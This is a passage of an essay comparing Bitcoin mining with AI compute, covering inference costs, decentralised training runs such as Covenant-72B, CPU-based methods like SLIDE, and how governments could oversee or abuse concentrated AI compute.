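Small owners' best prospect is running models rather than training them. Running models is more like mining than training is, because each user's request is independent of the others. A maker could design one inference chip and spread its cost over many buyers, as Avalon did for its mining chip with its first 300 orders. The chip might not need the newest manufacturing process, because with few users it would spend most of its time reading weights, and slower arithmetic would barely slow it down.

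Serving a model to only a few users is expensive. In the earlier example, a chip needs 10 milliseconds to read the weights of a 70-billion-weight model. It writes 800 tokens a second with eight users and can write about 25,600 with 256, because all the users share each reading. The chip costs the same per hour in both cases, so the owner with eight users pays 32 times as much per token. Mining has no comparable penalty, since a hash takes as much energy on a single machine as it does in a warehouse full of them. A marketplace could solve the problem by sending many people's requests to each small owner, but its operator would then hold a position much like a mining pool operator's.

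Used GPUs should also help spread AI compute more widely. Old mining machines tend to go to owners with cheaper electricity, and old GPUs have more uses than old ASICs. But large companies are finding ways to keep using their old chips. Google DeepMind (2026) reports a training method, Decoupled DiLoCo, that works over internet-scale bandwidth and can combine two generations of TPU, v5p and v6e, in one run. Google can use it to get more work from chips it might otherwise have retired.

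### Training across distant sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two approaches that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company spreads a run over several of its own sites. In decentralised training, many parties contribute machines over the internet and nobody has central control. Only decentralised training would spread frontier compute among many owners.

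Slow connections are the main technical obstacle to training a large model on home computers. In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works on different data, and shares its corrections with all the others after every step. Epoch AI estimates that for DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

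Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, show how far engineers can cut this traffic. Their model has 72 billion parameters. Each participant, or peer, trains its own copy for 30 steps without talking to anyone, then works out

change = model at the start of the round − peer's model after 30 steps

The peer's software divides the change into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each. It uses 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. The full block would take 131,072 bits at 32 bits per number, about 146 times as many. The software saves what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round. Each peer then downloads the other peers' changes, averages them and updates its copy.

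By this calculation, one peer uploads about 2 gigabytes per round, which takes between four and five minutes on the home connection Epoch AI assumes. Uploading the uncompressed change would take almost 11 hours, and ordinary training would require an upload after every step instead of every 30 steps.

The usual estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter in use, for each token of training data. It gives these totals:

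| Run | How it ran | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4's total is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience (Nous Research) | Internet, approved peers | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as large |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times as large |
| Marin, 2026 (planned total) | Donated compute | 535 billion, 23 billion in use per token | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 times as large |
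| Grok 4, 2025 | xAI's own cluster | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

Marin is an open research project, not a model trained over the internet. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the compute to a gift from the foundation run by Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife. One donor therefore gave an outside group about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B used.

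Covenant-72B is a technical success. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had almost twice as much training data. It did worse on some other tests, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Training was "open to anyone" only in a limited sense, because each peer was supposed to have at least eight B200 GPUs. These would cost $240,000 to $320,000 at Huang's prices, about as much as 40 to 50 new Antminers. Fewer peers took part than the schedule required, so Lidin and colleagues had to extend it.

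Central points of control also returned. A validator program tests whether each peer's change improves the model, then chooses which changes to include. A mining pool checks near misses in a similar way, but checking a hash takes almost no work, while the validator has to run the model. The peers also relied on one company, Cloudflare, to store the files they exchanged.

People with ordinary graphics cards can help train a large model if each card holds only a piece of it. Pluralis, a company that builds such networks, says it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. Its *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that nothing fundamental prevents training with volunteers, even though their connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre.

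Epoch AI agrees that much larger internet runs are feasible, at some cost in efficiency. Going from one group of machines to eight wastes about a third of the computing. Extending that pattern to 10,000 groups would mean doing six times as much work for the same result. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised networks can gather enough machines. In December 2025 it put the largest internet runs about 1,000-fold below the frontier, but growing 20-fold a year against the frontier's fivefold. The gap would then close by a factor of four each year:

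years to catch up = ln(1,000) / ln(20/5) ≈ 5

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years. But Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues call the largest such run so far, used no more computing than the top of the range Epoch AI had given three months earlier, so it did not narrow the gap.

Epoch AI uses two other networks to gauge how long the growth could last. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, could at its peak have done a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Gensyn's *GPT@home* makes a larger claim, that cryptocurrency-style networks can gather several orders of magnitude more compute than the largest planned cloud clusters. But Gensyn sells decentralised computing, and by Epoch AI's measure even the owners of Bitcoin's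 mining equipment have spent only enough for one large site.

Bitcoin also attracted that equipment by paying for it. The 450 new bitcoins issued each day are worth roughly $10 billion a year at about $63,000 a coin, half the peak price. Anthropic alone spent $8.9 billion on computing in half a year. A decentralised AI network would need a comparable source of money. Selling access to Covenant-72B can't easily provide it, because the model is freely licensed.

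Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving scores, suits scattered machines better. Most of the work is generating attempts, which machines can do separately, like guesses at a hash. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way for INTELLECT-2, but it trained INTELLECT-3, the model's larger successor, in a centralised setting.

Distributed training by large companies is advancing much faster. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google and the networking companies Cisco and Marvell are working on links between clusters in different regions. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Spreading a run this way makes the largest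 owners less dependent on any one power grid but doesn't add new owners.

### The argument for ordinary processors

In 2022 it still seemed possible that AI would stop needing specialised chips. Researchers in Anshumali Shrivastava's lab at Rice University had noticed that only a few of a neural network's units respond strongly to any input, while GPUs calculate all of them. Their program, SLIDE, used locality-sensitive hashing to find the units likely to respond. Unlike SHA-256, this kind of hash tends to give similar inputs the same output, so it works as a quick index. On one task, a 44-core CPU running SLIDE trained a network 3.5 times as fast as Nvidia's V100. A later version, developed with Intel, was up to seven times as fast.

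If the method had worked for AI in general, controls on AI chips would not have covered much of the world's useful hardware, including a large second-hand market in ordinary servers. But there were already good reasons to doubt that it would. The method needed networks in which few units respond, nobody knew whether it would work on very large systems, and few developers had adopted it.

Frontier developers have since become more dependent on AI chips. They have adopted part of the idea, in that many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token. Marin's model, for example, uses 23 billion of its 535 billion, or about 4 percent. But these models switch whole blocks of the network on or off, and each active block still consists of large matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU or TPU. A currency can choose a puzzle that favours CPUs, as Monero did with RandomX, because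 the puzzle only has to be equally hard for everyone. But an AI developer wants the best model for the money, so it has no reason to choose a method that makes its own hardware less effective.

### Which layers a government could reach

China's ban quickly shut down farms by cutting off their electricity, without officials having to identify every owner. But the owners kept their machines, so mining soon resumed in China and abroad, and Bitmain went on supplying farms in other countries. A government with authority over Bitmain and MicroBT could have cut off most of the world's supply of new machines, though existing ones would have kept running for years. Governments can also order a pool to refuse payments or close, but its members can move to a foreign pool within minutes.

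US export controls act higher up the chip supply chain, where a few designers and one foundry supply nearly everyone. They have encouraged smuggling and a separate Chinese supply chain around Huawei. Sastry and colleagues list both kinds of response among the risks of compute governance.

Large AI sites are far easier to find than mining farms. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch AI counted more than 60 such sites, running or under construction, in July 2026. Liang gives their combined capacity as about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the compute deployed worldwide. That implies a world total of about 44 million, but Epoch AI's estimate in May was around 20 million. Perhaps the 12 million includes chips not yet installed. If 27 percent is right, a regulator who inspected only these sites would see most of the biggest clusters but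 miss most of the world's AI chips.

An AI operator would be easier to shut down than a miner, partly because it can't move a liquid-cooled site for the rainy season. Many developers also rent their chips, so an order to the owner would stop the user as well. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site under construction where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI projects that the site will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents by late 2028, equal to a quarter of the world's total in May 2026. Oracle's position resembles that of a hosting farm, which can cut off machines against their users' wishes.

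Replacing the lost capacity would be much harder than it was in mining. After China's ban, higher earnings per machine helped Bitcoin's network recover within months. Rents for AI chips would also rise after a large shutdown, but new sites can wait years for a grid connection. A government that closed its own sites would therefore do itself lasting damage, and most governments want AI far more than China wanted mining. A developer that can find enough chips to rent in another country can copy its models there much faster than a miner can ship machines.

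Decentralised training runs would be the hardest for regulators to reach. Eight GPUs like those in Nvidia's recent racks would draw about 14 kilowatts, as much as four Antminers and too little for a power company to notice. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that regulators could lose the ability to detect runs and shut them down. It also warns of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run so that no part is large enough to trigger a reporting rule. China's experience suggests that small, scattered sites would survive a ban, but at the scale of 2026 they would fall far short of frontier compute.

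### Oversight and the abuse of power

Some writers think concentration makes oversight possible. In the interview, Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. He suggested a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, and thought regulators could work through cloud companies. A cloud company already knows how many chips its customers use and for how long, so it doesn't need to read their data. It can also cut off a dangerous user at once, which a chip seller can't do after delivery.

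Concentrated compute is also open to abuse. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn that companies might capture their regulators, and that officials might use control over compute for corrupt or authoritarian ends. They propose leaving small-scale computing unregulated, reviewing thresholds regularly and letting people appeal in court. They also disclose that several of the 19 people who wrote the full paper worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the rules.

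*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same facts. It argues that if hardware is the bottleneck, training methods that run on consumer machines would let networks of small actors build capable models themselves. Lidin and colleagues also want to reduce dependence on centralised infrastructure. If either project succeeded, it would weaken the oversight Heim has in mind.

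*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps growing, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade. One proposed safeguard is a chip that can form fast links with only a few others, which would make it hard to build a large cluster. But the paper cites research showing that large-scale training can manage with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. It also cites a sceptical writer, Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

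Mueller's argument fits small runs better than large ones. Anyone with enough GPUs can join a decentralised network, but the largest such run is still about a thousandth the size of Grok 4's training run. Until that changes, governments can probably find the biggest training runs, and the more pressing problem is how to limit what governments do with that power. Heim and colleagues describe one technical option: several parties would each hold part of a digital key, and a risky training run could start only if enough of them agreed. Like the miners who ignored Stratum V2, AI companies would gain no income from the extra work, so a government would probably have to require it.
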